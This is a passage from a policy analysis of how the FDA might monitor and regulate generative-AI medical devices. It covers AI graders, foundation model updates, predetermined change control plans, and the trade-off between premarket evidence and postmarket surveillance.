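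That last bias supports the FDA's expectation that even an AI grader used in benchmarking be independent of the manufacturer and the foundation model developer. Li and colleagues found that 90 of the 134 studies had used OpenAI models as graders, but a manufacturer that built its device on one of those models would need a grader from another developer. This independence makes shared errors less likely but can't prevent them, because models from two companies may have learned the same outdated guideline.

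AI graders seem to do best on narrow, factual questions. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) used GPT-5.1 for tasks such as extracting the final diagnosis from an answer or finding a diagnosis's position in a list. A clinician checked the results and found that, in every task, at least 95% of what the model identified was correct and it found at least 96% of what it should have.

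A manufacturer could use this by breaking a judgement about safety into simpler questions. For example, it could ask the grader whether the patient mentioned chest tightness and whether the chatbot recommended emergency care. A fixed rule could then send a clinician every conversation for which the grader answered "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second. This rule would have flagged the conversation with the man who carried boxes upstairs and was told to rest. It would miss dangers that nobody had written a rule for, so clinicians would still need to read a random sample of conversations.

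The choice of grader also affects privacy and consistency. Li and colleagues note that a smaller model trained for grading can run on an organisation's own computers, which helps if the organisation is not allowed to send patients' data to an outside company. Such a model may agree less closely with the best commercial models, but its results are more reproducible, which is valuable in monitoring because the aim is to compare one month with the next.

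### Matching the effort to the risk

The FDA is considering basing the amount of monitoring on a device's position in the two-axis risk framework, but Covington notes that it has not said how. MedTech Dive reports that the industry groups that opposed universal requirements in 2025 asked for a risk-based approach instead. AdvaMed, which represents device manufacturers, argued that existing quality rules already provide "robust mechanisms" for surveillance after sale.

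The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also wants monitoring to increase gradually with risk, but it objects to treating every function for patients as riskier than the same function for clinicians. It contrasts a tool that gives patients information to discuss at a future appointment with one that recommends changing a dose immediately. This distinction is sensible for monitoring because the appointment offers a chance to correct a mistake before anyone acts on it.

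The FDA's own examples of low-risk and high-risk functions suggest how a scaled programme might look. The figures here are illustrative.

| Function | Human review | What would prompt action |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on a poison ivy rash | About 240 conversations a quarter | A rise from 1% to 3% that a second sample confirms |
| Advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care | About 800 conversations a month, plus a separate sample about chest pain | A rise from 1% to 2% overall, or any clear increase in the chest-pain sample |
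| Starting orders for a clot-dissolving drug without supervision | Every order | A single seriously wrong order |

All three could also use re-benchmarking and automated drift checks, which cost little to repeat once the manufacturer has built them.

The third function needs a different approach because it would be used far less often. If a hospital's stroke system started 40 orders a month, clinicians could review every one, but reviewing 800 orders would take 20 months. A rise in the error rate from 1% to 2% could go unnoticed for most of that time, and each error could kill someone. Pooling data from many hospitals would shorten the wait, but the manufacturer would still have to investigate individual errors as they happened, without waiting for a statistically convincing trend.

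A chatbot can move between these levels of risk within a single conversation, so the manufacturer could not safely sort conversations by their opening question. A conversation that began with general information and ended with an instruction to skip a dose would go into the low-risk group, and clinicians would probably never read it. An AI grader could instead look for the most directive advice in each conversation and sort by that. Graders have done well on narrow questions of this kind, and sorting this way would let clinicians spend more of their time on conversations in which a wrong answer could do serious harm.

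## What should happen when the underlying model changes?

Monitoring can show that a device has changed. The manufacturer then has to decide whether to keep, correct or undo the change, and whether to ask the FDA first. The current rules assume that the manufacturer makes its own changes and can test each one before release. But if another company hosts the device's foundation model, that company may change the model without giving the manufacturer a chance to test it first.

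### Which software changes need a new submission

The manufacturer itself makes the first judgement. For devices that came through the 510(k) route, the FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes offers a series of questions:

1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity?
2. Does it only return the device to the specification that the FDA last cleared?
3. Does it create a new way for the device to cause serious harm, or call for a new or altered safeguard against such harm?
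4. Could it significantly affect clinical functions or performance that the intended use depends on?

If the answer to either of the first two questions is yes, or if every answer is no, the manufacturer records its reasoning and releases the change. If the answer to the third or fourth is yes, the manufacturer generally needs to submit a new 510(k). For Class III devices, the manufacturer instead files a supplement to its original approval.

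For the chatbot that tells people how urgently they need care, fixing a bug that cut off long replies would raise only the first two questions. A new foundation model would also raise the third and fourth, because it might reassure a patient whom the old one would have sent to hospital. The manufacturer has to test the device to answer those two questions, because a description of the new model isn't enough.

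The changed device is compared with the version the FDA last cleared, so a manufacturer can't avoid a submission by splitting a large change into small ones.

### Changes the FDA agrees to in advance

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets a manufacturer get some future changes authorised before the device goes on sale. Congress gave these plans an explicit legal basis in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A manufacturer that follows its authorised plan needs no new submission for the changes the plan covers. The FDA can require the plan to include performance requirements and a duty to notify if the device stops working as intended.

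The FDA finalised its advice on plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The current version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers all three routes to market. It recommends three parts:

- **Description of modifications:** the specific changes the manufacturer plans to make.
- **Modification protocol:** how it will develop, test and release them. In FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the earlier version, this part covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures.
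- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), the guidance also covers labelling and provides a flowchart for changes that still need a new submission. Yujan Shrestha of Innolitics has described a PCCP as "test-driven development, but you're getting your tests pre-approved". In test-driven development, programmers write the tests before the code.

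Fibresolve shows how this works for conventional AI. The software analyses chest CT scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that doctors have to distinguish from more than 200 related diseases. The FDA authorised it through the De Novo route with a PCCP (DEN220040). *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the first update. The original version used only the scan, and the update adds a second image model that also considers the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. When those details are missing, the software uses the original version.

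The plan required the new version to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity. It also had to be "non-inferior" to the old version, meaning the company had to show with reasonable confidence that neither measure had fallen by more than 10 percentage points. Both versions analysed scans from the same 300 patients. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6% and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%, so the update passed.

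The published totals imply that this successful update corrected the old version's errors on 8 of the 300 patients but introduced new errors on 2. The comparison used the patients from the study behind the original authorisation, which makes it fair to both versions but gives little evidence of how they would perform with newer scanners or at other hospitals. Staff of IMVARIA, the company that makes Fibresolve, co-wrote the paper.

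Few AI devices have such a plan. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), a news report on research led by Patryk Dabek of Washington University School of Medicine, gives the count as 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. Dabek and colleagues found that 72% of the PCCPs had all four elements they looked for, namely the three parts and a plan for notifying users. They called the low uptake a "missed opportunity" but could not identify why manufacturers weren't using PCCPs more.

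### Why a foundation model is hard to fit into such a plan

Fibresolve's maker knew what it wanted to add, trained the new component itself and chose when to release it. The maker of a chatbot built on a hosted model may control none of this. It cannot describe in 2026 what a supplier's 2028 model will be like. It also cannot write much of a protocol for data management or retraining, because the supplier does both and may disclose little about either.

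A continuously changing model causes a different problem, because a plan depends on the manufacturer having time to test a new version before it replaces the old one. If the model changes a little every week, a benchmark that takes three weeks to grade will describe a version that patients no longer use. The manufacturer could make time for testing by freezing the model and releasing changes in batches, but only if it controls the releases.

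A manufacturer might instead try to define the plan by its tests and ask the FDA to accept any future model that passes them. The current guidance probably does not allow this. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, a review that covers the 2025 guidance, says that a PCCP is not permission for "unrestricted model replacement". Caution is justified because a replacement model could pass every test and still introduce a fault that nobody thought to test for, such as deferring to a patient who insists that the pain is nothing.

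The approach is more promising for a device with narrow outputs. UpDoc's plan requires every later change to preserve the fixed rules that set the insulin dose. If a device uses a language model only to turn speech into a glucose reading, its maker could specify an acceptable error rate for that task and test any replacement model against it.

### The options in the discussion paper

The options that Arnold & Porter describe run from a record in the manufacturer's quality management system to FDA authorisation before release, with a PCCP in between. The FDA has not assigned particular changes to them, and it asks about suppliers' updates separately, in Question 24. For the chatbot, a reasonable division might look like this:

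| Change | Possible treatment |
|---|---|
| A fix that restores the behaviour the FDA authorised | Record in the quality management system |
| A revised chest-pain guideline among the retrieval sources | PCCP, with extra chest-pain cases in the test |
| A supplier's new model version, with the same intended use | PCCP if every safety test passes, otherwise FDA authorisation |
| A new function that advises on drug doses | FDA authorisation before release |

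The third row is the most difficult. If every new model version needed FDA authorisation, manufacturers might stay on old models to avoid the expense, even when newer ones were safer. If keeping a record of the change were always enough, the FDA might learn of a harmful update only from injuries. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) argued in a letter that predates the 2026 consultation that the FDA should apply existing tools such as PCCPs first and write new guidance only where they prove too rigid. That approach would suit the first two rows and the last but leaves the third unresolved.

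### Following one update

Suppose the chatbot's supplier announces on 1 March that it will retire the current model on 30 April, 60 days later, and offers a successor. The manufacturer runs its 1,000 benchmark cases on the device with each model. Clinicians grade each answer as a pass or a fail without knowing which model wrote it. At five minutes an answer, grading the successor's 1,000 answers alone takes 83 hours.

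| | New model passes | New model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model passes | 910 | 30 | 940 |
| Old model fails | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| Total | 928 | 72 | 1,000 |

The pass rate has fallen from 94.0% to 92.8%, a loss of 1.2 percentage points. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired results like these, ignores the 952 cases where the models had the same result. It asks whether the other 48 split more unevenly than chance would explain:

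(30 − 18)² ÷ (30 + 18) = 3.0

The result would have to exceed 3.84 to be significant at the 5% level. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time (11% by the exact version of the test). A manufacturer whose only rule was "no significant decline" would release the update.

That would be a mistake, because the test has not shown that the models are equally good. The 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of 0.2 points to a loss of 2.6. If the true loss is 1.2 points, the manufacturer would need about 2,600 cases for an 80% chance of a significant result. Under such a rule, a worse model is more likely to pass if the benchmark is small.

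A non-inferiority test like Fibresolve's avoids this flaw because the manufacturer has to show that any loss is small. The result depends heavily on the margin. The update would pass with a margin of 3 points but fail with a margin of 2. With Fibresolve's margin of 10 points, the manufacturer could accept a model that newly failed 90 cases and newly passed only 10.

Small losses can also add up. Five successive updates that each lowered the pass rate by 1.2 points would take it from 94% to 88%, even if no single drop was significant. The manufacturer should therefore compare each new version with the one the FDA authorised as well as with its immediate predecessor. The supplier may retire the authorised version, so the manufacturer needs to run each case on it several times and save the answers before that happens.

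None of these tests measures how serious the 30 new failures are. Suppose 26 are minor, such as an answer that leaves out when to see a doctor about a rash, but in the other 4 the new model tells someone with signs of a heart attack to rest, and none of the 18 new passes involves an emergency. Four new failures against no new passes is not significant either, because even a completely one-sided result needs at least six cases to reach the 5% level. For emergencies, the manufacturer therefore needs a rule that doesn't depend on statistical significance, under which a single new failure stops the release until somebody has investigated it.

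The manufacturer starts its investigation with more runs, because the answers vary, and tests each of the 4 cases 20 times on each model. The old model passes all 80 runs. The new one fails once in each of the first two cases, 7 times in the third and all 20 times in the fourth. The new model is clearly worse on the third and fourth cases. The single failures in the other two could be chance or a rare fault that the old model lacked, and 20 runs per case are too few to tell which.

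The manufacturer now has three choices.

Accepting the new model is hard to defend when it has two confirmed failures in emergencies, even if it is better at everything else.

The manufacturer could **adjust the device** by adding an instruction to recommend emergency care whenever a patient reports chest tightness. It would then have to rerun all 1,000 cases, because a new instruction can change answers on other subjects or, as in Afrasyab's experiment, make a model too cautious. The manufacturer would also need new chest-pain cases, because its engineers would have written the instruction after seeing the ones that failed.

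**Staying on the old model, or rolling back to it,** is the safest choice in March, but this option ends on 30 April. After that, the manufacturer could switch to another supplier's model, which is a bigger change and needs the same tests. It could also restrict the device, for instance by replacing its replies about chest symptoms with a fixed message to seek emergency care, but that would send some people to hospital unnecessarily. If neither works, the manufacturer would have to suspend the product.

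The manufacturer may not have time to get the adjusted device cleared before the old model is withdrawn. If the device needs a new 510(k) and the manufacturer applies on 1 April, a review as quick as UpDoc's, about twelve weeks, would end in late June, eight weeks after the withdrawal.

### When nobody announces the update

A supplier might also change the model without notice. The nightly test Innolitics proposes could catch this, though a small test is better at detecting a change than at finding what makes the change dangerous.

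Suppose the manufacturer runs 50 of its 1,000 cases each night, and the same update arrives unannounced. The update changes the result in 48 of the 1,000 cases, so the 50 have a 92% chance of including at least one changed case, but only about a 19% chance of including at least one of the 4 dangerous ones. Results also vary from night to night without any update, so the manufacturer would have to set its alarm above that normal variation. When the alarm goes off, the manufacturer should therefore run the full benchmark immediately, starting with the emergency cases. In the meantime, patients are already using the new model, and only the supplier can bring back the old one.

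### Fixed versions, notice periods and logs

Innolitics advises manufacturers to negotiate "version pinning" and notice of changes with their suppliers now. Pinning means the device uses a specific dated version of a model instead of whichever is current. This gives the manufacturer a stable device to test and prevents most unexpected changes.

Pinning has limits when another company runs the model. In the GPT-4o experiment, a dated version of the model behaved differently in May and June 2026, which suggests that a version name may not guarantee identical behaviour. A pinned version also lasts only until the supplier retires it. When Gemini 3.5 Flash was retired, requests for it went to its successor. In a medical device, that would mean an untested model answering patients. The device would be safer if it rejected any reply from a version its manufacturer had not approved and showed a fixed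 message instead.

If a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, a manufacturer can run its own copy, which the developer cannot retire. The manufacturer then chooses when to change the model, but it also has to host and secure it.

Suppliers have publicly promised very different amounts of notice before retiring a model. In 2025, Anthropic promised customers at least 60 days for publicly released models, while Amazon, which hosts models from several developers on its Bedrock service, promised at least six months. Both companies wrote these policies for customers of every kind and could revise them. In November 2025, Anthropic also promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. That would make it possible to bring an old model back, but it does not entitle a device manufacturer to use one.

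In the example, 60 days was enough to find the fault and try one correction, but not to obtain a new clearance. Six months would probably have been enough for both. A manufacturer should work out how long its slowest likely route would take and ask for at least that much notice in its contract. A small manufacturer may not get that much notice, but it could instead choose a supplier with longer standard terms or keep a second model tested and ready.

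If a log records which model version wrote each reply, the manufacturer can later check whether complaints about chest pain began with an update. It could not do this if the supplier changed the model without changing the version name. Hall Render recommends that companies review their arrangements for versioning, notice, audit rights and incident response. If a contract promised notice but gave the manufacturer no way to inspect the records, the manufacturer would have to rely on the supplier's account of what happened.

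### Would a foundation model master file help?

The proposed "Foundation Model Device Master File" would use a programme the FDA already runs for confidential information about components. Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc, a lawyer quoted in Morrison Foerster's *4 Questions About the FDA's Approach to Generative AI* (2026), compares it with drug regulation, where a company that makes gel capsules may not want to reveal its ingredients to the drug companies it supplies, but the FDA needs to know them to assess the finished drug.

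According to Hall Render, a file could describe the model's architecture, the sources of its training data, its known failures, its results on health benchmarks and for different groups of patients, and its guardrails. It could also include commitments on updates and details of whether audit logs are available. One file could support many manufacturers' applications, so that each would not have to obtain the same information. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and every manufacturer would still have to prove that its own device was safe and effective.

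The file's confidentiality is a drawback for managing updates, because the developer would send the information to the FDA without having to show it to the manufacturers who rely on the file. An FDA reviewer might therefore know that a new version handles medical questions differently while the manufacturer, who has to decide whether to release it, does not. Update commitments would help manufacturers only if the developer also published them or put them in its contracts. The developer would also have to revise the file for each new version, or the file would soon describe a model that no device used.

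The main objection, which the FDA itself raised, is that developers have little reason to file. Medical devices are probably a small part of a large developer's business, and training data details are commercially sensitive. Innolitics replies that a file could set a developer apart from its competitors, because manufacturers would prefer a model that made FDA review easier. The firm sells help with such reviews, but its argument is plausible for developers that want health-care customers. The file's confidentiality partly reduces the concern about trade secrets.

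The capsule comparison is less reassuring on incentives. A capsule maker that refuses to cooperate with the FDA loses much of its market, but a foundation model developer that refuses loses only the customers who make regulated devices. It may keep even those customers if all its competitors also refuse.

A shorter file might attract more developers. For updates, the FDA and manufacturers mainly need to know how much notice the developer will give, how long each version will remain available, whether a version's behaviour can change without a change of name, and what the logs record. A developer could disclose all of this without revealing anything about its training data.

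## Could monitoring after sale make up for weaker evidence before sale?

In Question 18, the FDA asks whether it should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks in return for more monitoring after sale. The chatbot that tells people how urgently they need care, for example, might go on sale after making no errors on 300 test cases instead of 3,000, or without a prospective clinical study.

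The law limits how far the FDA can let monitoring after sale make up for weaker evidence before sale. A device that goes through premarket approval or the De Novo route needs a "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness before it is sold, whatever its maker promises to do later. The FDA can only decide how much uncertainty that standard allows.

### The case for the exchange

Innolitics argues for the exchange more forcefully than anyone else. A premarket study covers one version of the model and one test population, both fixed months before launch. By the time patients use the chatbot, the manufacturer may have rewritten its prompt and the supplier may have replaced the model. Monitoring examines the version patients are using. Innolitics adds that premarket studies can bankrupt a company before it earns anything, and that any serious manufacturer will monitor its device anyway.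 On this view, the exchange would save companies money and give the FDA more evidence.

Innolitics has a commercial interest here, because its clients would launch sooner and spend less. But its argument is worth answering, because its point about outdated studies is correct.

Some harms are also too rare for any practical premarket study to measure. The FDA's 2015 guidance *Balancing Premarket and Postmarket Data Collection for Devices Subject to Premarket Approval* gives the example of contact lenses. In the 1980s, some lenses were approved for 30 days of continuous wear, but companies cut the limit to 7 days after a study linked long wear to severe corneal infections. In the late 1990s, manufacturers developed a material that let more oxygen reach the eye and asked for 30 days again. The infections were too rare for a normal study to show whether the new lenses were safer. The FDA accepted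 a large premarket study of milder eye problems, followed by a much larger post-approval study covering about 5,000 patient-years of wear.

Even the FDA's most demanding review misses many problems. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) describes research in JAMA that found serious recalls for more than a third of the high-risk therapeutic devices approved over the past decade. The researchers found no major, consistent pattern in which devices had these recalls, and concluded that the FDA may need more surveillance after sale. These findings are a good argument for adding monitoring but a weaker one for removing premarket tests, since a lighter review might have let through even more faulty devices.

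Delay can also hurt patients. If the chatbot would get some people to hospital in time who would otherwise stay at home, each month of further testing leaves such people without that help. According to 24x7, a trade magazine for hospital equipment staff, the American Hospital Association told the FDA in its response to the 2025 request that detailed monitoring plans, with additional controls where appropriate, could streamline clearance.

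### The case against it

Under the exchange, patients would bear more of the risk. A company that skips a study saves money, but patients then use the device with less evidence that it works. They may also have little legal recourse. Stanford Law School's *The Growing Use of the FDA Breakthrough Devices Program and Recalls* (2026) points out that federal law shields manufacturers of devices with premarket approval from much liability under state law, apparently even when the FDA expedited the review.

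A company also has less reason to finish a study once its product is on sale, because a delay no longer costs it revenue. The results can only confirm what the company already tells its customers or give the FDA grounds to restrict the product. Patients have less reason to take part too, because they can get the device without joining a study.

A lawyer at Epstein Becker Green, a firm that advises device manufacturers, wrote in 2024 that most companies that had sought a faster route to market in exchange for postmarket studies later regretted it. Users do not want to be bothered with the studies, and it is hard to design one that produces meaningful results.

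Weak premarket evidence makes monitoring less effective. The manufacturer needs a reliable baseline to tell whether its device has got worse, and a small premarket test provides a poor one. Monitoring can also take months to detect harms that are rare or that affect a small group of patients.

Finally, a manufacturer can collect some real-world evidence before sale without exposing patients to the device's advice, by using shadow deployment, which keeps the output hidden. This works well for software that drafts X-ray reports. It works less well for a chatbot, because the patient has to see each reply to answer it. A clinician could approve every reply before the patient saw it, but that would be slow and would not show how patients behave without a clinician. The case for accepting weaker evidence before sale in return for monitoring afterward is therefore stronger for conversational devices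 than for most others.

### How quickly would a bad device have to come off the market?

The two sides disagree mainly about how long a harmful device would stay in use. A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the chatbot prevents 10 serious injuries a month and a 20% chance that it causes 30. The FDA can require a decisive one-year study first, or allow sale now and remove the chatbot if it turns out to be harmful.

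Waiting a year costs 0.8 × 10 × 12 = 96 expected injuries that the chatbot could have prevented. Selling it now adds 0.2 × 30 = 6 expected injuries for each month that a bad chatbot stays on sale. The two costs are equal at 96 ÷ 6 = 16 months. Over five years, the results would be:

| Policy | Expected injuries prevented, after subtracting those caused |
|---|---|
| One-year study first, then sale only if the chatbot is good | 384 |
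| Sale now, bad chatbot removed after 3 months | 462 |
| Sale now, bad chatbot removed after 16 months | 384 |
| Sale now, bad chatbot removed after 3 years | 264 |
| Sale now, bad chatbot removed after 5 years | 120 |

These inputs are invented, and the answer depends on them. If a bad device would cause 100 injuries a month instead of 30, the FDA would have less than five months to remove it. If it would cause 30 a month but the chance of a bad device were only 5%, the FDA would have more than six years. Waiting for a premarket study would also be less attractive if the study might reach the wrong answer. The totals also don't show that a bad chatbot would injure different people from those a good one would have helped.

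In the model, accepting weaker evidence before sale in exchange for monitoring afterward would often be worthwhile if required studies usually produced results within about a year and the FDA acted on them. Both conditions can be checked against the historical record.

### What the FDA already allows

For devices that need premarket approval, section 513(a)(3)(C) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act already requires the FDA to consider whether postmarket controls could reduce the effectiveness data it would otherwise demand. The agency's 2012 guidance on weighing benefits and risks goes slightly further. If the FDA is likely to reject a device because its effectiveness is uncertain, it will consider approving the device on condition that the company collects more data.

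The FDA updated that guidance in August 2019, according to *Uncertainty remains* (2019), a note by the law firm Hogan Lovells. On the same day, the agency published *Consideration of Uncertainty in Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approvals* (2019), which lists the factors that make uncertainty more acceptable. They include the seriousness of the illness, the lack of good alternatives, the difficulty of running a large study before sale, and the likelihood that the company will finish collecting data on time after sale.

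The 2019 document also gives a hypothetical example of how much smaller a premarket study might become. In it, a breakthrough treatment has to succeed in more than 70% of patients, and it succeeds in 74% of those studied.

| Uncertainty accepted | Patients needed before sale | Confidence that the true rate exceeds 70% | Data required after sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 535 | 97.5% | None |
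| Modest | 385 | 95% | A modest study |
| High | 125 | 80% | Robust collection, for instance through a registry |

The company in the last row needs 410 fewer patients. But if the true success rate were exactly 70%, the treatment would pass about one time in five instead of one in forty. The FDA expected to accept that much uncertainty only in rare circumstances.

These precedents fit generative AI imperfectly. Most examples in the 2015 guidance involve a familiar technology with one well-defined question left open, such as whether a pacemaker lead will still work after five years. For a completely new lead design, the agency wrote that it would want more premarket data and less uncertainty. Open-ended chatbots are new, they can change after approval, and nobody can list in advance all the ways they might fail. But they are also difficult to test before sale, which the 2019 guidance lists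 as one factor in favour of accepting uncertainty.

The FDA has rarely seemed eager to use this flexibility. Brennan (2016) reported in *FDA Looks to Fine-Tune the Balance Between Premarket Device Data* that the agency had reviewed every device type with a premarket approval from before 2010 to decide whether to move some data collection to after sale. Yet ten years later, Lenz described the agency as reluctant on the FDA Law Blog, which suggests that little changed in practice. Lenz thinks that if the agency made the trade for generative AI, it might do something similar for other devices.

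The FDA has sometimes accepted weak evidence without asking for more later. RAPS described a study by Kadakia and colleagues of 75 therapeutic devices with breakthrough designation, authorised between January 2016 and September 2024. Inside Health Policy reported that the agency usually required no postmarket study, even when the evidence lacked statistical testing or rested on surrogate endpoints (indirect measures of patient benefit, such as a test result). Patients are then treated with devices whose benefit is uncertain, and nobody is required to resolve that uncertainty.

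The FDA's pilot programme TEMPO goes much further than any of this guidance, because it collects real-world data on devices without premarket authorisation. According to MedTech Dive, one participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to deliver cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone. Results from TEMPO could be the first direct evidence of how well monitoring after sale makes up for weaker evidence before sale in generative AI devices.

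### Do companies finish the studies they promise?

The record for devices is mixed. In 2015 GAO, the audit office of Congress, reviewed studies that the FDA had required when it approved high-risk devices. Of the 225 still running, the FDA considered 182 (81%) to be progressing adequately and 43 to be delayed or otherwise inadequate. Completed studies had taken about three years on average, and the longest almost seven. FDA officials told GAO that difficulty enrolling patients was a key reason for delay.

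A study that makes adequate progress may still not lead to published results. Research summarised in *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* found that companies had completed and published about one in three required studies within eight to ten years of approval. *Medical Devices Applying for Outpatient Medicare Supplemental Payments* has more recent figures, but for only 10 studies. By September 2024, companies had completed five, in a median of three years. Two were still running, two were late and one had ended early.

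The FDA's public database of these studies includes one that resembles the AI case. In December 2023, the agency approved AvertD, a genetic test for the risk of opioid addiction, on condition that the company ran a further study. The FDA listed that study as delayed in July 2026. In August 2026, it gave the same status to the study of The Tether, a spinal implant for scoliosis that it had authorised seven years earlier.

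The results are worse for surveillance ordered under section 522 of the Act, which the FDA often uses when a safety concern emerges after sale. GAO found that 90% of the 392 studies ordered between May 2008 and February 2015 were for orthopaedic devices and products such as surgical mesh. Epstein Becker Green analysed the agency's data in July 2024 and found that "surprisingly few" of the studies had reached completion. The agency had terminated many of the orthopaedic ones because the company could not fulfil them, and had merged many others. In June 2026, the FDA's public *522 Postmarket Surveillance Studies Database* still listed progress as inadequate on a jaw-joint implant study that the agency had ordered in February 2011.

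The FDA already lets companies sell some drugs on early evidence, such as shrinking tumours, if they later confirm that patients benefit. This is called accelerated approval. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* examined cancer drugs approved this way after trials with no comparison group. Of 67 US drugs still awaiting confirmation, 18 (27%) had missed their deadline. By the end of August 2025, companies or the FDA had withdrawn 23 approved uses that rested on such trials, after an average of five years (range 1.3 to 10.1).

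In the earlier model, the FDA had 16 months to remove a bad device. A typical device study takes three years and a typical cancer drug withdrawal takes five, both far too long to meet that deadline.

Companies do sometimes keep their promises. A 2026 study by Siebert and colleagues, reported by RAPS, examined 370 drugs approved from 2016 to 2023. At approval, 59 of them had at least one postmarketing requirement or commitment of the kind the study covered, and companies had completed the work for nearly nine in ten of these. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that companies finished confirmatory trials sooner if they had started them before accelerated approval.

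Penalties may also matter. *Delays in Pediatric Studies Required Under the US Pediatric Research Equity Act* found that nearly half of the required studies in children ran late. At the time, the FDA could fine companies for late studies in adults but not for late studies in children. It sent letters about a few of the delayed studies, and most of those studies were still unfinished years later. The researchers suggested that enforcement might work better if it began when a company missed its first milestone, long before the final deadline.

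This history applies only partly to a chatbot. Slow enrolment, the main cause of delay for implants, would matter much less because every conversation already passes through the manufacturer's computers. Clinicians could start reading a sample on the first day of sale. A manufacturer can also switch software off within minutes, while a surgeon may have to operate to remove a faulty implant. But conversation logs can't show what happened to the patient, and a study that matches chats to hospital records could be as slow as the earlier device studies. The manufacturer might also hesitate to switch off a product that provides most of its revenue. So the poor record of device studies is a weaker objection to monitoring what a chatbot tells people than to promises to study their health afterwards.

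### Which legal tools could enforce the bargain?

The FDA has several ways to hold a manufacturer to a promise, and the choice depends largely on how the device reached the market.

| Tool | Devices it reaches | What the FDA can do |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions of approval | Those with premarket approval (Class III) | Require studies, regular reports and particular labelling |
| Special controls | Class II device types | Require every device of that type to meet set requirements, such as a monitoring plan |
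| Section 522 order | Class II or III devices that meet at least one of four criteria | Order surveillance at authorisation or later |
| Withdrawal of approval | Those with premarket approval | End permission to sell, after offering the company a hearing |

Conditions of approval are the strongest of these tools. If a company fails to start or finish a required study, the FDA can withdraw the approval and can treat the device as misbranded, which can lead to seizure, an injunction or fines. But 96% of AI devices have come through the 510(k) route, where these conditions do not apply.

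Special controls, which Jessica Paulsen of the FDA raised in 2024 as a way to require monitoring, look more promising. According to RAPS, Paulsen said that generative AI may raise new safety questions that require a De Novo request. Manufacturers that later used the first device as their predicate would have to meet the same controls. They might also benefit from the lighter premarket evidence the FDA had accepted for that device, so one decision to accept less evidence could set the standard for a whole group of products.

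A section 522 order requires at least one of the following:

- failure of the device would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences
- the FDA expects significant use in children
- the device is an implant meant to stay in the body for more than a year
- the device sustains or supports life and people use it outside hospitals and similar facilities

The chatbot would probably meet the first criterion if the FDA counted a dangerously wrong answer as a failure. It might also meet the second if many parents used it. A tool that advises adults on poison ivy would probably meet none of the criteria. A company that refuses to comply with an order breaks the law, but Epstein Becker Green found that the FDA had largely stopped issuing them by 2024.

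Removing a device from the market is harder if it did not go through premarket approval. The withdrawal procedure in the 2015 guidance does not cover devices that came through the 510(k) or De Novo routes, so the FDA would probably have to rely on a recall or on action against a misbranded product.

### Where Congress might have to act

The FDA has declined to say whether its existing powers are sufficient, and Arnold & Porter call the need for legislation an "unanswered question". Current law clearly allows some ways of accepting weaker evidence before sale in exchange for monitoring afterwards, such as including a monitoring plan among a De Novo device's special controls, but it is less clear that it allows others.

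The provision on reducing premarket data, section 513(a)(3)(C), refers only to effectiveness and only to premarket approval. The FDA's legal authority would be less certain if it used monitoring to make up for doubts about safety. Monitoring is also an awkward substitute for evidence in the 510(k) route, because the FDA uses that route to decide whether a new device is equivalent to an old one.

Congress has lowered the standard of evidence by law before. In 1990 it let the FDA authorise devices for rare conditions without proof of effectiveness, and in return limited the companies' profits and required a local ethics board to approve use of the device at each facility. An authorisation that expired automatically if the monitoring data did not arrive would probably need a similar law. Lenz adds that the quality management rules might need revision to address drift.

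Funding is another obstacle. Companies pay fees that fund much of the FDA's device review, and the agency negotiates with the industry over how to spend them. The National Center for Health Research's *NCHR Public Comment on FDA Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA) VI* (2026) objects that under the proposed agreement, fee revenue for real-world evidence "shall be devoted solely to advancement of premarket uses". If that restriction stays, the FDA would need other money to pay staff to read the monitoring reports that are meant to make up for weaker evidence before sale.

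### Conditions that would make the exchange defensible

Accepting weaker evidence before sale in return for monitoring afterward is easiest to defend when a wrong answer does limited harm, premarket tests can't answer the remaining questions, and the manufacturer can detect problems within weeks. It is very hard to defend for a system that orders clot-dissolving drugs on its own. For devices in between, such as the chatbot, four conditions would remove most of the objections.

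The manufacturer could limit the rollout at first, starting with 2,000 conversations a month instead of 50,000, and have clinicians read each one within a day. At five minutes each, that is about 167 hours of work a month. It could also limit the subjects the chatbot discusses, for example by having it give a fixed reply about chest pain until there was enough evidence on that subject. The FDA has allowed something similar for laboratory tests that detect both common and rare targets, where the software hides the results for rare targets until the company has enough data to support them.

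The manufacturer has to set the sample size and stopping threshold before launch, when it does not yet know which numbers would suit it. Suppose it may expand the rollout only if clinicians find four or fewer unsafe conversations among the first 2,000. A chatbot with a true unsafe rate of 0.1% would pass about 95% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.5% would pass only about 3% of the time. The rollout can stop as soon as a fifth unsafe conversation appears. At a rate of 1%, that would happen after about 500 conversations on average, so about 5 people would have received unsafe advice. In a full release at the same rate, 500 people would have received it in the first month. A single missed emergency should also pause the rollout.

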